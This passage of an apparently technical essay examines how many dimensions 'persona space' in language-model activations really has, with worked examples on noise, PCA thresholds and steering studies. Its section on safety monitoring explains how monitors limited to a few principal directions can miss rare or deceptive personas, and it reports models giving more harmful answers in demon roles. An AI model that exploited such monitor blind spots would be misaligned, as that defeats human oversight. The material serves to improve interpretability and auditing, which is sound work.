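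The count also depends heavily on the strongest component. Suppose there are 400 other components, with variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Reaching 70% of the total variance takes 4 components if the strongest holds 60% of it, and 19 if the strongest holds 36%. These are the counts for Gemma and Llama. Two models could differ this much just because one direction is stronger, even if their personas were otherwise the same.

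Averaging over many responses lowers the dimension count too. Suppose the noise in the running example is what remains after averaging 100 responses per concept. The table shows how the population spectrum changes with more responses if everything else stays the same.

| Responses per concept | Noise variance per direction | Components for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 523 |
| 1,200 | 0.083 | 105 |
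| 5,000 | 0.02 | 2 |

Averaging a role's responses removes noise, which improves the measurement of its average character. But it also removes real variation, such as the difference between how a pirate answers a question about money and one about grief. A low count for averaged vectors therefore does not mean that individual responses vary in only a few ways. The averages can also differ greatly in precision. A role vector based on ten responses has about 120 times the error variance of one based on 1,200, so a few poorly measured roles could account for a large part of the tail.

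### Three dimensions of meaning

In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and found that three dimensions summarised the ratings well: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in the fixed vectors that models store for each token.

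One study used 301 words and 28 scales from a recent survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The direction for each scale, such as kind–cruel or foolish–wise, was the average difference between the vectors of ten pairs of antonyms. A word's score on the scale was the cosine between its vector and this direction. In the Gemma 3 models, the scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.3 to 0.7.

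The first three principal components of the scores explained 40 to 55% of the variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated, each component would explain 3.6%, and three would explain 11%. With only 301 words, chance correlations would raise the total for three to about 17%, so the scales are clearly related. The first component was evaluation in all three sizes of Gemma. The second separated bland from savoury and blank from colourful, which is closer to vividness than to potency. The third was roughly activity.

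Kozlowski and colleagues took the number three from the survey tradition and describe no rule that would select it over four or five. The other 25 components hold about half of the variance. The result also concerns how words score on the scales, but the scale directions themselves are much less concentrated. Many pairs of directions have cosines below 0.05, and many others have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. If the typical cosine is 0.15, the uncentred participation ratio of the 28 directions is about 17. The scores can be more correlated than the directions because word vectors vary more along some directions than others, and scales that overlap with the same high-variance direction share its variation.

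This shared variation seems to carry meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that gives the vocabulary equal variance in every direction, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

They then tested whether overlapping directions interfere with each other. They moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model to place the word on a different scale. Making "winter" more beautiful, for instance, might also make it kinder. For directions a and b of length 1, the expected side effect follows from

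(w + s·a)·b = w·b + s(a·b).

Shifting a word by s along direction a also moves it along direction b by s times the cosine between the two directions. The measured side effects did grow with this cosine. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

This is good evidence that the angles between the scales matter to the model's answers. But the prediction uses the cosines between all 28 directions, so it would hold whether they occupied three dimensions or twenty. To test whether three dimensions are enough, the researchers could predict the side effects from a three-dimensional approximation of the directions and measure how much accuracy they lose.

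### The vectors, the model and what the model uses

A sentence such as "persona space is low-dimensional" can express three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence from the Assistant Axis study |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen vectors vary mostly along a few directions | The eigenvalues, the number of vectors, a suitable null, and agreement between separate batches of responses | The eigenvalues and number of vectors, but no null |
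| The model represents the whole domain in a few dimensions | Directions that also describe new roles from other sources and contexts, and a count that levels off as the list grows | A trait list with a similar first component |
| The model uses only a few dimensions to produce personas | Interventions on the retained directions and on everything left over | Interventions on the Assistant Axis and the first component |

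Lu and colleagues also applied their components to 18,777 responses to real user prompts to measure how much of the variation in ordinary chat lies within persona space. The components captured 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance. Personas could account for less of the variation than this, because activations can move along a persona direction for other reasons, such as a change of topic. They could also account for more, because the remaining variance may contain information about personas that the role vectors missed.

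Their steering results only partly support the third claim. They show that one direction affects behaviour, but many others could affect it too. Capping also worked less well along the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, than along the Assistant Axis.

Swapping activations between roles would test the claim more fully. While a model plays a pirate, a researcher could replace only the part of its activations within the retained directions, using values recorded while the model played an accountant. If the model then behaved like an accountant, the retained directions would be enough to determine the role. The researcher would also have to run a separate test that replaces only the part outside those directions. If the model still behaved like a pirate, the discarded directions would not matter for this pair of roles.

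Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, build on the low count to discuss which entity would have the mental states if a language model had any. They start with one candidate, the model as it runs through a single conversation, and add two more. The first is the part of a conversation during which the model keeps the same persona, so a drastic change of persona would start a new mind. The second is the set of mechanisms behind a persona, so the same mind would appear in every conversation where the model adopts that persona.

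Both new views require personas to be stable patterns that can be recognised again. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a low-dimensional persona space helps to meet this requirement, because a few dimensions could organise a seemingly endless catalogue of characters. They contrast the four components in Gemma with its thousands of activation coordinates, but the relevant comparison is with the 447 dimensions that 448 centred vectors can span. They call the evidence promising but limited, since it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

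Much of their argument would hold with a higher count, since a space with 20 or 50 dimensions could still organise personas well enough to help predict behaviour. It is harder to meet the requirement that personas occupy separate regions with boundaries between them, which matters especially for the view that one mind spans many conversations. The number of dimensions has no bearing on this, because personas could blend smoothly into one another along a single line or form distinct clusters in a hundred dimensions.

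Beckmann and Butlin offer other evidence for separate regions, such as the finding that different kinds of harmful training data push models towards much the same "evil" persona. They also ran a small experiment on persistence. After Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious, they altered the stored activations from its earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They then asked the model who it was. Its replies described it as a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the alteration, and as a language model in all ten trials with it. This supports the idea that past persona activations help to sustain the current persona, but the experiment again concerns only one direction.

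### What safety monitoring could miss

Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that low-dimensional structure is encouraging for safety, because features such as safe–unsafe may share a small subspace that is easier to audit and control. Their argument would hold if the model used only the retained directions. If it also uses others, a monitor restricted to the retained ones will miss what the model represents along the rest.

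In The Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in various roles and then sent them a harmful request. Position on the assistant axis had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, which leaves about three-quarters or more of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, so a monitor that tracked only the axis would treat them alike, even though models gave more harmful answers as demons.

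Rare personas are especially easy to miss, because the variance along a direction depends on how many concepts on the list differ along it. In Gemma, with 448 role vectors in 4,608 coordinates, principal component analysis can detect a direction only if its signal variance exceeds 3.2 times the noise variance. If the direction separates half the roles from the other half, the two groups have to be 3.6 noise standard deviations apart. If it separates a single role from the rest, that role has to be 38 noise standard deviations away. Principal component analysis could therefore miss a deceptive persona that appears once on the list, even if it differs greatly from the others.

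Removing the estimated directions also doesn't fully remove the true ones. In the running example, the estimated third direction has an overlap of 0.47 with the true one, so projecting it out leaves about 53% of the true direction's squared length. If the analyst had kept only three directions, the fourth and fifth would remain almost untouched. Weighting each direction by its estimated reliability would avoid a sharp cut-off, but an undetected direction would still get almost no weight.

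A better check is to remove the directions, train a new classifier on what is left, and test whether it can still identify the concept in new texts. For a known danger, collecting examples and building a direction for that danger is also more effective than hoping it appears among the leading components of a general list.

### A reporting procedure

The first four steps below are enough for a claim about the chosen vectors. A claim about the whole domain also needs concepts from an independent source, and a claim about what the model uses needs the fifth step.

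1. **State what went into the matrix.** Give n, d, the layer, the source of the concept list and the number of texts behind each vector. Describe any centring or rescaling, and say whether some concepts appear more than once.
2. **Name the null.** Say what the random data preserve. To rule out estimation error, use differences between vectors built from separate texts. To show that a domain is unusually low-dimensional, use an equally long list of unrelated concepts.
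3. **Give several estimates.** Publish the full list of eigenvalues with the participation ratio, the stable rank and the number of components above the null. If the participation ratio is meant to describe a wider population, correct it for noise and sample size.
4. **Show stability.** Repeat the analysis on separate halves of the texts and separate halves of the concept list. Compare whole subspaces first, and name individual axes only if they also recur. Plot the count against the number of concepts.
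5. **Test causally.** Intervene on the retained directions, on random directions of the same size, and on everything the analysis discarded. Measure the effects on concepts and prompts that played no part in choosing the directions.
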